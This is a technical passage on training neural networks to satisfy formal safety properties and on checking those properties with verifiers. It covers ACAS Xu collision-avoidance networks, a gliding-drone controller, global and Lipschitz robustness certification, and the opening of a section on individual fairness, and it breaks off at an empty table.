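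Verifiers have the same difficulty, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that each "or" on the inputs drastically increases the computation needed. For a yes/no input encoded as 0 or 1, the usual workaround is to allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. In training, the same workaround would let the search return a violation at 0.5, a value the input can never take, and correcting it would reduce the network's accuracy.

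### Conditions that tie inputs together

Some preconditions have no constant bounds. Kessler and colleagues want their gliding drone to follow the line $y = -x$, where $x$ is the horizontal position and $y$ the height. The condition "at least 2 metres above the line" is the half-space $x + y \ge 2$, so the lowest allowed $y$ depends on $x$.

PGD can search a half-space, because the projection has a formula. For the condition $a \cdot z \ge b$, the nearest permitted point to $z$ is

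$$z + \frac{\max(b - a\cdot z,\ 0)}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a.$$

Each input also has its own range, so the search must alternate this projection with clipping to those ranges. Suppose the two inputs must sum to at least 2, $x$ may not exceed 41.71, and a step ends at (41, −41). The projection gives (42, −40), and clipping gives (41.71, −40), whose sum is 0.29 too low. Each further round halves the shortfall. The alternation adds a little arithmetic to each search step, and it fits DL2's scheme, which allows any convex region with a fast projection.

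Using boxes instead is simpler but less accurate. With the drone's input ranges, the smallest box around the half-space contains nearly all positions, about half of them below the 2-metre mark. Covering the half-space with one-metre-wide strips, each with its own constant bound on the height, takes 42 boxes and still leaves an error along the edge.

Flinkow and colleagues approximate the half-space with a different box for each data point. They replace the drone's horizontal position in the condition with that of the data point, $x_0$, so the condition becomes a constant bound on height, $y \ge 2 - x_0$. This is accurate if the search also keeps the horizontal position at $x_0$, but their definition bounds only the height, and in the framework every unbounded input varies over its full range. For a data point at $x_0 = 20$, the region therefore includes the position (5, −18). The line is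 at −5 there, so the drone is 13 metres below it, but the property still requires the drone to pitch down.

They list the restriction to boxes as a limitation and mention convex hulls, the smallest convex regions containing a set of points, as more accurate but requiring a lot of computation to construct. The shape also affects which verifiers can be used. Kessler and colleagues note that not every verifier can handle conditions that relate inputs to each other, and that Marabou, which they used, is one of the most general.

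### ACAS Xu property 2: from sensor readings to a box

The designers of ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. According to *Reluplex*, 45 networks that together take less than 3 megabytes can replace it. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. Property 2 applies to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn. The permitted ranges below are for property 7, which covers the widest region.

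| Input | Permitted range | Condition in property 2 | Side of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | at least 55,947.691 | 55,947.691 to 60,760 |
| Direction of the intruder (radians) | −π to π | none | −π to π |
| Heading of the intruder (radians) | −π to π | none | −π to π |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | at least 1,145 | 1,145 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | at most 60 | 0 to 60 |

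The box covers 7.9% of the distance range and 5% of each speed range, so it contains about 0.02% of the permitted inputs. About one in 5,000 training readings drawn evenly from all permitted inputs would fall inside it, whereas every step of a search confined to the box would.

Flinkow and colleagues use this property as their worked example, but their formula puts the intruder's speed limit of 60 feet per second in the vector of lower bounds when it belongs in the vector of upper bounds. They describe all three conditions as lower bounds and leave every upper bound at its maximum, so the printed formula covers intruder speeds from 60 to 1,200 feet per second. That range includes intruders faster than the aircraft itself and excludes every intruder slower than 60. The error doesn't affect their experiments, because they trained no ACAS Xu network; the training data are not public.

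The direction of the scores can cause a similar mistake, because a high score marks bad advice. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses property 2 as a benchmark but counts an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. A loss built from that version would train the network to advise a turn when the intruder is distant and slow.

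The Reluplex verifier proved property 2 for one of the original networks and found violating inputs for the other 35. *Reluplex* describes this as acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Training for the property would have removed behaviour that the paper treats as harmless, so a wrong specification can do damage even if the training works perfectly.

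### Losses for "at least one turn scores higher"

The postcondition of property 2 is an "or" of four comparisons. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 0.5 and all four turns score lower, so the property fails. Each turn's violation is 0.5 minus its score. The table shows how strongly three losses push each turn's score up, with two settings for the soft minimum.

| Turn | Score | Violation | DL2's product | Smallest violation | Soft minimum, $p=5$ | Soft minimum, $p=20$ |
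|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.307 | 0.258 |
| Weak right | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0015 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.035 |
| Strong left | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.005 |
| Strong right | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| **Value of the loss** | | | 0.0003 | 0.05 | −0.136 | 0.032 |

DL2's product gives every turn some gradient, but the largest is only 0.006, against 1 for the smallest-violation loss, so the rule would have little effect next to an ordinary training loss. Scores ten times larger would raise the largest gradient a thousandfold, to 6. Flinkow and colleagues rescale the whole logical loss to match the ordinary one, which corrects the average size. Within a batch, however, an input with violations ten times larger than another's still gets a thousand times the weight.

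The smallest-violation loss, which Gödel logic uses, doesn't have this scale problem, but it raises only the "strong right" score. Capucci and colleagues warn that sending the gradient through only one branch of an "or" gives fragile results. If fitting the training data keeps the "strong right" score from rising, the loss still doesn't raise "weak left", which is only 0.05 further away.

QLL, the signed logic from the 2026 MNIST experiments, uses a soft minimum for "or":

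$$-\tfrac{1}{p}\log\Big(\sum_i e^{-p\,a_i}\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the violation for turn $i$. Its gradients always add up to 1, and every turn gets a share. Its value lies below the smallest violation by up to $\log(4)/p$, however, so it errs towards "true". With $p=5$ the loss is −0.136 even though all four comparisons fail, and in this example the sign comes out right only once $p$ reaches about 12. Training can still use the gradient, but a negative loss no longer means that the property holds.

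An image-recognition experiment gives some evidence on smooth rules for "or". In *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, Flinkow and Monahan (2026) trained a network to read the visible faces of a die and required that it never report two opposite faces together. This rule is an "and" of three "or"s, because at least one face in each of the three opposite pairs must be absent. When each colour value could change by up to 8/255, a verifier proved the rule for none of the test images after ordinary training, 16.2% after training with DL2, and 100% after training with a new logic that has smooth connectives. Accuracy was 85.8% with ordinary training, 82.6% with DL2 and 78.9% with the new logic. Because the new logic also replaces the clipped comparison with one whose gradient never vanishes, the experiment doesn't show how much the smooth "or" contributed.

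### Keeping the precondition out of the loss

If the precondition $P$ stays in the formula, DL2's loss for the implication is the product $L(\neg P)\cdot L(Q)$. For property 2, $\neg P$ means that the intruder is too close, the aircraft is too slow, or the intruder is too fast, so $L(\neg P)$ is itself the product of the reading's distances to the three bounds.

A reading that lies 1,000 feet, 20 feet per second and 30 feet per second inside the bounds, with the scores from the table, has a loss of 1,000 × 20 × 30 × 0.0003 = 180. If a programmer first divides each input by the width of its range, as is common, the same reading and scores give a loss of about 0.000000002, so the choice of units changes the weight of the rule by a factor of 80 billion.

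The product also gives little weight to violations near the three bounds, as it does near the edge of an ε-ball. Its first factor pulls a search that maximizes the loss towards the corner farthest from those bounds, where the intruder is stationary and 60,760 feet away and the aircraft is flying at 1,200 feet per second. The loss is zero everywhere outside the box, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow. A search that starts from a random permitted reading has about a one in 5,000 chance of starting inside the box.

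Using the precondition as the region avoids all of this, because the loss then contains only $Q$.

### Preconditions that mention the network's own output

An implication is true whenever its precondition is false. Training can exploit this when the precondition depends on the network's output, by changing the output so that the precondition is false. It cannot do so when the precondition concerns only sensor readings, because changing the network's parameters doesn't change the readings.

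Suppose the rule is "if the network's confidence exceeds 0.9, its output must not move by more than a set limit". This is a form of confidence-based robustness, which Cordeiro and colleagues mention as a recent type of property that tolerates instability near decision boundaries. If the confidence at some input is 0.92 and the output moves by 0.3 more than the limit, DL2's loss is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. Its derivative is 0.3 with respect to the confidence but only 0.02 with respect to the violation, so the loss pushes fifteen times harder towards lowering the confidence than towards steadying the output. Once the confidence has dropped to 0.9, the loss is zero and the output is as unstable as before.

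The framework does not allow the precondition to refer to the network. This keeps the region fixed during training, so the search can project onto it. But a user can move the condition into the postcondition, as in "the confidence is at most 0.9, or the output stays within the limit". This formula has the same loss as when the condition is in the precondition, and the network can still satisfy it by keeping its confidence at or below 0.9, even if the output exceeds the limit.

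One remedy is to treat the confidence as a constant when computing the parameter update, so that the gradient flows only through the output. Ordinary cross-entropy also discourages the escape, since it penalizes low confidence on correct answers. ACAS Xu avoids the problem by design. Several of its properties depend on the previous advisory, an earlier output of the system, but the designers treat it as a fixed setting and use a separate network for each value. Property 9, for example, requires a "strong left" for a nearby intruder even if the previous advisory was "weak right". A verifier checks the "weak right" network on the full input box, whether or not the system ever issues that advisory.

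### A controller for a gliding drone

Because the ACAS Xu data are not public, Flinkow and colleagues tested their framework on the gliding drone, a simulated, centimetre-scale craft modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. It steers by shifting its centre of mass. Kessler and colleagues trained their own version of the controller, a neural network, to imitate a hand-tuned conventional controller. They recorded 24 of the conventional controller's actions in each of nine simulated flights.

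Its six inputs are the velocities along the drone's two axes, the pitch rate, the pitch angle, and the horizontal and vertical positions. The output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193, and higher values make the drone pitch down. The four properties are:

1. If the drone is at least 2 metres above the line, the output is at least 0.187, so the drone pitches down.
2. If it is within 2 metres of the line and its pitch angle is between −0.786 and −0.747 radians, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
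3. If it is up to 2 metres above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the output is at most 0.187, so the drone pitches up.
4. If it is within 2 metres of the line, the output is Lipschitz robust with $L = 0.3$.

Flinkow and colleagues trained separate networks for each property. The results for the Lipschitz property are in the discussion of robust regression above, and the table gives the results for the other three. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the target output.

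| Property | Training | Error (× 0.001) | Random draws pass (%) | Pass under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.36 | 96.88 | 34.38 |
| | DL2 | 0.66 | 100.00 | 98.44 |
| | Fuzzy logic | 0.69 | 100.00 | 98.44 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.36 | 23.44 | 0.00 |
| | DL2 | 1.04 | 100.00 | 95.31 |
| | Four fuzzy logics | 1.08 to 1.12 | 100.00 | 82.81 to 85.94 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
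| | DL2 | 1.23 | 100.00 | 95.31 |
| | Fuzzy logic | 1.16 | 100.00 | 92.19 |

Training for a property greatly improved the pass rate under attack in every case, but errors grew by a factor of 1.8 (property 1, DL2) to 6.0 (property 4, fuzzy logic). As a share of the output range, which is only 0.012, they rose from 3% to between 5.5% and 18%. Kessler and colleagues say the behaviour that property 3 describes does not occur in the data, which is consistent with the ordinary network's failure on every random draw.

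The pass rates reported for the drone are all consistent with a test set of 64 points, though the paper does not state the size. For example, 34.38% is 22 of 64, 95.31% is 61 of 64 and 98.44% is 63 of 64. The test set could be a larger multiple of 64, but 64 is about 30% of the 216 actions that Kessler and colleagues recorded, and 30% is a common share to hold out for testing. If the 64 points are independent, 61 passes are compatible with a true pass rate of about 87% to 98%. At that size, DL2 leads fuzzy logic on property 3 by two test points, too few to rank the logics. It leads on property 2 by six to eight test points, but each figure comes from a single training run.

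The test points are also far from independent. If the definitions are taken literally, the region for property 1 depends only on the data point's horizontal position, and each region contains the regions for all data points further to the left. A single violating input can therefore make many tests fail, or pass wrongly if it is hard to find. Properties 1 and 3 also conflict as printed. An input at a height of −9 can fall into property 1's region for a data point at $x_0 = 20$ and property 3's region for one at $x_0 = 10$. One property requires an output of at least 0.187 and the other an output of at most 0.187, so a controller trained for both would have to output exactly 0.187 there. Since no network was trained for more than one property, the experiment could not reveal the conflict.

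The definition of "moving fast" contains another slip. Flinkow and colleagues define it as a velocity along the drone's $x$-axis of at most −0.3 metres per second, but they give that input a range of 0.97 to 3.49. No permitted input meets the condition, so the framework's rule would make the region empty. Kessler and colleagues put the same bound on the velocity along the $y$-axis, which ranges from −0.61 to −0.04, and Flinkow and colleagues probably intended to do the same.

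### Verifying the drone controllers

Kessler and colleagues used Marabou to check drone controllers, including some trained with DL2 and Gödel logic. For the half-space conditions, they looked for the smallest distance from the line, $y^*$, at which they could prove each property. A smaller $y^*$ means a better controller, and training had aimed for 2 metres.

| Property | Ordinary | Adversarial (Lipschitz) | DL2 | Gödel |
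|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least $y^*$ above the line: pitch down | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| At least $y^*$ below the line: pitch up | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Within the input ranges that Flinkow and colleagues list, the largest possible value of $x + y$ is 41.71 + 4.20 = 45.91, so no permitted position is 46 metres above the line. The smallest is 0.48 − 41.68 = −41.20, so none is 42 metres below it. Marabou therefore apparently proved the pitch-up property for every network, and the pitch-down property for the ordinary network, only once the region was empty. Training helped with the pitch-down property, but a guarantee that starts 27 metres above the line is of little use, as Kessler and colleagues acknowledge.

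This differs greatly from the attack results, in which DL2 passed the pitch-down property at 63 of 64 points with a threshold of 2 metres. The regions differ in shape, and Kessler and colleagues report differences in network structure and unresolved problems with the solver. The attack may also have missed violations, as it did in the MNIST experiments.

The results for the fast-dive property conflict in the opposite direction. Marabou proved the property at every $y^*$ for every network Kessler and colleagues tested, including the ordinary one, while the ordinary network of Flinkow and colleagues violated it on every random draw. The networks differ, so both results may be right. But a verifier also proves any property whose precondition no input satisfies, and an error in a bound or in the input scaling could have made the precondition impossible to satisfy. Searching with the verifier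 for one input that meets the precondition would show whether this happened.

Each of these properties concerns a single output, but safety depends on the whole flight. Kessler and colleagues therefore used CORA, a tool that computes a region containing every position the drone can reach. They let the starting height vary between 1.43 and 4.29 metres and kept everything else fixed. With the controller they had trained using a Lipschitz loss, the drone was guaranteed to be within 2 metres of the line after 20 seconds. With the ordinary controller, it was not. They caution that the difference may partly reflect how well each network had learned to imitate the data. Some of these computations took more than eight hours, and varying several starting values at once made the computed region grow uncontrollably.

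### Controllers that get their guarantees in other ways

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) starts from sets of states that lead safely to a target and trains a network to steer through them past obstacles, without searching for violating inputs. It then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a sample of test runs into a confidence statement, to certify with 99.9% confidence that a new flight stays within safe sets and reaches the target. This guarantee covers the whole flight, unlike the drone properties, but it applies only to flights drawn from the same distribution as the test runs, and rare starting states may still fail.

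Another method for ACAS Xu leaves the network unchanged. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an earlier design that divides the input space into boxes along the grid of the original lookup table. A verifier checks whether the network's possible advisories in each box agree with the table, and the system stores the table's entries for boxes where they may not. In flight, a check module uses the table's advice if the current reading falls in a stored box and the network's advice otherwise. The 2026 paper replaces the verifier with a test of every grid point, which confirms agreement at those points but not between them.

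## Properties around training points and properties of the whole input domain

Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier keeps the right label within 0.1 of every image in its test set. The proof does not cover a new photograph unless the photograph is that close to a test image. A collision-avoidance property is instead proved over a fixed box of inputs, so the proof covers any future sensor readings inside the box. Papers on property-driven training use "global" for both kinds of region, and also for a third that contains every possible input.

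### Three meanings of "global"

Fischer and colleagues call a DL2 constraint global if it restricts inputs outside the training set, but its regions are still balls around training images or line segments between them. New handwritten digits rarely lie in these regions. If one pixel is white in a new digit and black in a training digit, the two are at distance 1 in the maximum norm, so the new digit is far outside a ball of radius 0.3 around the training digit. DL2's training can therefore help with most new digits only if the network generalizes from the training digits.

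The segments between pairs of images reach furthest from the data, and DL2 did worst on them. Each point on a segment is a mixture of two images, and the constraint requires the network's output there to be close to the same mixture of the two images' outputs. Training raised constraint accuracy from 17.58% to 42.19% on MNIST and from 21.24% to 53.16% on Fashion-MNIST, while the ball constraints all reached more than 98%. The constraints differ in more than their regions, so distance from the data may explain only part of this gap.

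In the 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues, a global property sets constant lower and upper bounds on each input variable, which together define a box. A proof of the property covers every unseen input inside the box, whatever distribution it comes from. A controller with five input variables can check in flight whether the guarantee applies to the current reading by making ten comparisons. The reported experiments do not use global properties. The MNIST regions are cubes around images, and the paper defines each drone property "locally for an input".

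In the third sense, the property holds for all inputs in the domain, or for all pairs of nearby inputs. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) use the word this way in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. Such a guarantee covers any unseen input without a membership check, but the network must satisfy the property on random noise as well as on meaningful images.

### Training without data points

For a fixed box $H$, the worst-case loss does not depend on the data point, so it moves out of the average over the data:

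$$\min_\theta\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},y)\sim D}\big[\ell(\hat{x},y;\theta)\big] + (1-\lambda)\max_{x\in H}\ell_Q(x;\theta).$$

The framework's formula averages the maximum loss over the training examples. For a property of the whole input domain, every example has the same maximum, so the average equals that maximum if it is computed exactly. A search can return a different value for each example, because the example sets its start point. Suppose that in a batch of 64 examples, one search finds a violation of 5 and the other 63 end at a signed loss of −1. The average is −0.91, which suggests that the property holds, and the violating input gets 1/64 of the weight in the update. Each result is a lower bound on the same maximum, so the largest, 5, is the best estimate. The batch should therefore work as 64 restarts of one search.

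Data points are also poor starting points for the search. Few of them are likely to lie inside the narrow box of ACAS Xu property 2, and projection moves the others onto its edge. For example, it moves an intruder 20,000 feet away to 55,947.691 feet, the minimum distance in the box. Starting points drawn at random from the box are better spread out and require no dataset.

The property term needs no labels either, because the postcondition refers only to the network's outputs. The ordinary loss still needs labelled examples. Without that loss, a network could satisfy property 2 by giving "clear of conflict" a low score for every input, including those where a collision is imminent.

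The measures of success also change when all test points share one region. The property then holds for all of them or for none, so a reported constraint security of 70% would mean that the property is false and that 30% of the searches found a counterexample. Constraint accuracy is still meaningful as an estimate of the share of the box that satisfies the property.

### How much of a region can samples cover?

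With only five inputs, as in an ACAS Xu network, sampling can cover the whole region densely. The table is for a million random points in a cube with side length 1, where an input is covered if some sample lies within 0.05 of it in the maximum norm. The last column gives the number of parts produced by halving every side once.

| Inputs | Share of the cube covered | Parts after one cut per side |
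|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 0.999 | 32 |
| 10 | at most 0.0001 | 1,024 |
| 50 | at most $10^{-44}$ | about $10^{15}$ |
| 784 | at most $10^{-778}$ | about $10^{236}$ |

Each sample covers at most a fraction $0.1^d$ of a cube with $d$ dimensions, so with a few more dimensions, any fixed number of samples covers almost none of the cube. Larger balls help little. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the ball around an MNIST digit fills at most $0.6^{784}$ of the cube of possible images, and the balls around all 60,000 training digits together fill at most $10^{-169}$ of it. Most of the remaining images are noise that nobody would submit to a digit classifier, which is a good reason to state image properties around data points.

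The network could still violate the property at a covered input that lies between samples. A bound on how fast the property's loss changes can exclude such violations. If the loss changes by at most 10 times the distance between two inputs, a signed loss below −0.5 at a sample rules out any violation within 0.05 of it. With five input variables, losses below −0.5 on a grid of 100,000 evenly spaced points would prove the property over the whole cube.

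### Splitting the box and training on bounds

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, use computed bounds instead of samples. Their method, abstraction-refinement training, takes a property with a box as its precondition and repeats the following steps:

1. For each part of the box, compute bounds on the network's outputs and the largest violation that these bounds allow.
2. Update the weights to lower this violation along with the ordinary loss on the training data.
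3. Split parts of the box further, guided by their losses, so that the next bounds are tighter.
4. Stop when the largest allowed violation is zero in every part.

At that point the property holds in every part and therefore in the whole box. Training itself produces the proof, so no separate verifier is needed.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network for a car that watches one object. The network's inputs are the object's speed $v$ towards the car and its angle $\theta$, and its outputs are scores for "report" and "ignore". The property requires "report" to score higher for every $v$ from 0 to 5 and every $\theta$ from 0.5 to 2.5. Before training, interval bounds put the "report" score between −4.25 and 6.25 and the "ignore" score between 0.125 and 7.625. Under these bounds, the "ignore" score could exceed the "report" score by up to 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875.

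The real worst case is at $v = 5$ and $\theta = 0.5$, where "ignore" leads by 6.375. Almost half of the computed violation comes from the looseness of the bounds. Cutting each input range in half gives four parts, whose computed violations range from 3.125 to 9.125. The largest is closer to the true worst case, and its gradient is a better guide for updating the weights. After 11 iterations and 76 parts, the computed violation reached zero everywhere.

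On ACAS Xu, *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) compares abstraction-refinement training with a method that adds a correcting layer to the network. Of the 45 original networks, 36 violated at least one of their safety properties. Abstraction-refinement training made all 36 safe, with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and kept the other nine safe, with an accuracy of 94.3%.

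The paper describes this as a loss of nearly 6 points. The original training data are not public, so each network's test set consists of 5,000 random points labelled by the original network. The original therefore scores 100%, and the loss measures how often the retrained network disagrees with it. A repaired network has to disagree wherever the original broke a rule, but the nine networks that were already safe lost just as much, so the rules do not explain the loss. Retraining on incomplete data or training for tight bounds may explain it. Labelling random points with the original networks would also have let Flinkow and colleagues train an ACAS Xu network on a true global box.

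Splitting the input domain works here because five input dimensions need few cuts. For an image, cutting each dimension even once produces far too many parts, so a method would have to find the few directions in which a cut matters.

### No classifier keeps its label everywhere

Classification robustness cannot hold over a whole domain if the classifier assigns more than one label, however much computation is used. Suppose the domain is a box and the classifier assigns label A to an input $a$ and a different label B to an input $b$. Place equally spaced points $p_0 = a, p_1, \dots, p_n = b$ on the straight line from $a$ to $b$, with $n \ge \lVert a - b\rVert/\epsilon$, so that neighbouring points are at most $\epsilon$ apart. Let $p_{k+1}$ be the first point whose label is not A, which exists because $b$ has label B. Then $p_k$ has label A and is within $\epsilon$ of $p_{k+1}$, so classification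 robustness fails at $p_k$.

The proof works for any rule, continuous or not, that assigns one label to each input. It also works for any connected domain, because any two points in such a domain can be joined by a chain of short steps. If the network's scores are continuous, as they are for ReLU networks, there is a point on the line where label A ties with another label, and the property fails there for every $\epsilon$, however small. Only a network that gives every input the same label is robust everywhere, so training on the worst case over the whole domain would push the network towards a single label.

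This argument does not apply to robustness around data points as long as the balls around points with different labels do not overlap, which requires the points to be more than $2\epsilon$ apart. In the maximum norm, every image is within 0.5 of the uniformly grey one, so with $\epsilon = 0.5$ no classifier can be robust at two images with different labels.

### An extra class for inputs near a boundary

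Leino and colleagues repair the definition by allowing the network to abstain. Their classifier has an extra class, $\bot$, for inputs too close to a decision boundary. The classifier is globally robust if any two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other get the same label or at least one of them gets $\bot$. On the line from $a$ to $b$, a strip of abstentions now separates the labels. A network that always abstains satisfies the definition trivially, so accuracy must count abstentions as errors.

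The network does not learn when to abstain. It computes the score of $\bot$ from the other scores. Let $j$ be the class with the highest score $y_j$, and let $K_i$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of class $i$'s score. Then

$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,\{\,y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\epsilon\,\}.$$

Within distance $\epsilon$, the score of class $i$ can gain at most $(K_i + K_j)\,\epsilon$ on the top score $y_j$, so the label cannot change within the ball if $y_j$ exceeds $y_\bot$. Suppose the scores are (3, 1, 0), every $K_i$ is 2 and $\epsilon = 0.3$. Then $y_\bot = 1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$, and the network predicts the first class. With scores of (3, 2, 0), $y_\bot$ is 3.2 and the network abstains.

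This certifies each answer on a ball of radius $\epsilon$. Global robustness for pairs of inputs at distance $\epsilon$ requires only radius $\epsilon/2$. If the answers at two such inputs are each certified on a ball of that radius, the midpoint between the inputs lies in both balls, so the two answers must agree.

Training uses ordinary cross-entropy with the extra class included, and $\bot$ is never the correct label. For the scores (3, 1, 0), cross-entropy is 0.17 without the extra class and 0.49 with it. Training can reduce this gap by increasing the correct class's lead or by making the network less steep. The loss covers every perturbation within the radius without a search for adversarial examples. Leino and colleagues got better results from a version modelled on TRADES. Its loss is the clean loss plus a term for the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the extra class.

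Leino and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constants by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector in Euclidean length. This global bound applies to every input, so it can be computed once after training. A local bound, computed separately for each ball, would be tighter but slower to compute. They prove that if a classifier's local bounds certify a finite set of points, there is a classifier whose global bound certifies the same points. The proof uses a function that grows with the distance to the nearest boundary between labels, but it does not show that training will find such a function.

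The table shows their results in percent. All radii are Euclidean, so a radius of 1.58 on MNIST allows a change of only 0.056 per pixel if spread evenly. "Certified" is the share of test images whose label is correct and guaranteed by the bound. Randomized smoothing, in the last column, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Its guarantee holds only with high probability.

| Dataset, radius | Unaltered images | PGD attack | Certified | Best earlier deterministic method | Randomized smoothing |
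|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 97.4 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 | 47.9 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 64.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 16.9 |

The method outperformed the earlier deterministic ones in all four cases and randomized smoothing in two. It certified the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while smoothing took more than ten hours. Its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower than the 85.7% reached by a conventionally trained network of the same design.

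On MNIST at the larger radius, the 19-point gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy comes from weak attacks, loose bounds or both. On CIFAR-10, the product of the norms was 15.8, while the steepest slope that Leino and colleagues found was 11.0. If 11.0 were the true Lipschitz constant, certified accuracy would rise from 58% to about 64%. For the conventionally trained network, the product was 12 million, too large to be useful for certification.

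### Certified Lipschitz networks in 2025 and 2026

Most later work fixes the Lipschitz constant in advance. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the whole network does too, so it needn't be estimated afterwards. *Lipschitz Thinking* sorts the methods by where they impose the constraint. Some add a penalty to the loss, which gets close to the constraint but doesn't guarantee it. Others, such as BRONet (2025), learn unconstrained parameters and use a fixed formula to convert them into weights that always satisfy the constraint. A third group, including LipNeXt (2026), starts with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the lengths of vectors, and changes the optimizer so that they stay orthogonal after each step. LipNeXt reportedly scales to billions of parameters.

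With Euclidean distances and a Lipschitz constant of 1, a label cannot change within a radius of the lead divided by $\sqrt{2}$. *Lipschitz Thinking* shows why a large lead alone is not enough to make a label safe. On one CIFAR-10 image, a conventional network had a lead of 10.2 but lost it within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz network's label was guaranteed up to about 0.24.

The loss therefore has to produce large leads. The successors to the abstaining network differ mainly in how their losses distribute this emphasis across classes and images. EMMA (2023) requires the full radius only against the closest rival class. BRONet puts less weight on images whose lead is already large, which leaves more capacity for the rest.

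More training data also raises certified accuracy, but large gains need much more of it. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, Prach and Lampert found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. If those are percentage points and the trend continued, 20 more points would take 16 times the data. Using images from generative models as some of the extra data has added up to 8 points.

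The certificates also depend on the code that computes them. Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier for globally robust networks and found exploitable errors in the reference implementation by Leino and colleagues. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on a large share of them. This does not show that the 2021 results are wrong. In those results, accuracy under attack is always higher than certified accuracy, as it should be.

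The power method, the usual algorithm for computing the spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. An underestimate of 1% in each of ten layers inflates the radius by about 11%. Gram iteration, a newer algorithm, approaches from above, so stopping it early makes the radius too small, which is safe. Rounding remains a concern, since LipNeXt trains at reduced numerical precision to save computation.

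Lipschitz-based certification largely does not extend to transformers. Their standard attention layers multiply the input by weights that themselves depend on the input, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds over all inputs. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes for these layers, but according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, no transformer is known to have been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

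### Output limits that can hold everywhere

A network can satisfy output-distance and Lipschitz robustness everywhere and still assign two labels, because its scores can change gradually while the label switches. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and the scores $(x, 1 - x)$. Each score has Lipschitz constant 1, so two inputs at most 0.1 apart never differ by more than 0.1 in either score. Both properties hold on the whole domain, although the label changes at 0.5.

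Stating an output limit over the whole domain makes it much stronger, though. Walk from $a$ to $b$ in steps of at most $\epsilon$, as in the proof about labels. Each step changes the output by at most $\delta$, so

$$\lVert f(a) - f(b)\rVert \;\le\; \left\lceil \frac{\lVert a - b\rVert}{\epsilon}\right\rceil \delta,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For inputs at least $\epsilon$ apart, this amounts to a Lipschitz bound with a constant of $2\delta/\epsilon$. Around isolated data points, an output limit has no such consequence, because the steps between the balls are unconstrained.

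The MNIST property of Flinkow and colleagues would restrict a network severely if it held for every possible image. It lets each output change by at most 0.05 between images within a distance of 0.3 in the maximum norm. No two images are more than 1 apart in this norm, so four steps of at most 0.3 connect any pair, and no output could vary by more than 0.2 over all images. A network that outputs probabilities could not give "seven" a probability of 0.9 on one digit and 0.1 on another. It could still pick the right labels, but only with low confidence. Flinkow and colleagues imposed the property only near the data.

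## Training for individual fairness by searching over similar individuals

Individual fairness requires a model to give nearly the same result to people who are alike in every respect that matters for the decision. Like output-distance robustness, it limits how far the output may move. Training for the two works similarly, except that fairness training searches for a similar person instead of a slightly altered image.

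### A property over pairs of people

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They assume a metric $d$ that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and require the model's outcomes for two people to differ by no more than the distance between them. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, use a version with two thresholds:

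$$\forall x, x' \in X:\; d(x,x') \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x')| \le \delta.$$

$X$ contains every possible person, and $f(x)$ might be the probability that a bank approves a loan.

The maximum norm used in image robustness treats all pixels alike. A fair metric gives little or no weight to sensitive attributes such as race and gender, so the region around a person is long in those directions and thin in the others. Some attributes are categorical, with no values in between.

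The property compares two freely chosen inputs, so no single input can violate it. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) therefore uses a product network, which places two copies of the network side by side and takes a pair of people as one input. The property then has the usual form, with "the two people are similar" as the precondition and "the two outputs agree" as the postcondition.

### Two applicants and a linear score

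Suppose an employer scores applicants by $f = 0.6q + 0.3z + 0.2g$. Here $q$ is a test result and $z$ describes the applicant's neighbourhood, both scaled from 0 to 1. The variable $g$ is 1 for members of the majority group and 0 for others.

| Applicant | Test result | Neighbourhood | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
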